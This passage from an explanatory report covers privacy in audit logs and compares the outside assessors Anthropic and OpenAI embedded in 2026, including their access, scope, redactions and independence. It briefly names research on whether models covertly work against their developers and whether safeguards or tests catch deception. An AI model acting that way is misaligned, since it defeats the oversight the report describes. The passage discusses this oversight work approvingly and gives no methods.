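**Personal data in the log.** A log that copied Ms Holm's phone number into every entry would spread the data Hugo wanted to protect, so the sample entry names the fields but leaves out their contents. An ordinary hash would not hide the number, because anyone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, which nobody can test this way without the secret key. Text that auditors need to read goes into an encrypted or restricted store. If Ms Holm asks the company to erase her data, it can delete that text without breaking the chain.

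Separation of duties can also protect identities. One country's system for identifying agents splits the information linking an agent to its owner across two public agencies. Anyone who wants to identify the owner has to legally compel both agencies to disclose their part.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Greta's employer pays her and can decide which records she sees. AI laboratories have the same problem on a larger scale, since the public depends mostly on the laboratories' own accounts of the risks their models pose. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

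Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. For the same reason, METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work.

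A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' own announcements describe:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
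| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it describes its access as not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September.

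The two companies' terms differ in other ways too:

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | An agreed question for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, set in advance; METR may dispute cuts in public | Confidential information; Apollo and Transluce may explain how cuts affect their conclusions |
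| Delay | Reports may have to wait while Anthropic considers redactions | OpenAI may also request a delay |

The difference in scope matters most for independence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's assessors are therefore closer to Farah, who validates a system, than to Greta, who audits what people and agents did with it. METR's team at Anthropic can do some of both. A company that decides what question an assessor answers can also steer the assessor away from a problem without censoring anything.

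Access to staff also matters because employees can tell an assessor where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. At OpenAI, assessors cannot read internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who has not been approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such assessments exist yet. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

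Redactions can make a report's conclusions impossible to check without changing them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that report, a broader right than it has over the new team's work. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the report was separate from the embedded programme. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

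That argument is reasonable for some details, but readers have to trust Anthropic about which ones. Having someone outside the company's management compare the two versions helps. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can disclose when redactions meaningfully affect its conclusions. This improves on the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring. After that review, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but they published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut.

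Delaying a report can do as much damage as redacting it if a company releases a model before the public learns of a fault in it. A short delay is justified when the report describes a security hole that the company still has to fix. For other findings, a fixed limit on delays would stop a company from blocking publication through repeated requests. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had asked developers to allow timely publication.

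Both companies also choose their assessors, and experts raised concerns about this in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters report, published by The Indian Express. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if its contract lets it publish freely. Anthropic strengthens this incentive for new partners by offering three levels of access. Partners at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after its current review.

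Financial ties create a similar problem. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture is harder to judge by that standard. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators.

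METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the more independent of the two because METR can look more widely and publish findings about the company's conduct. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or decide which records they may see.
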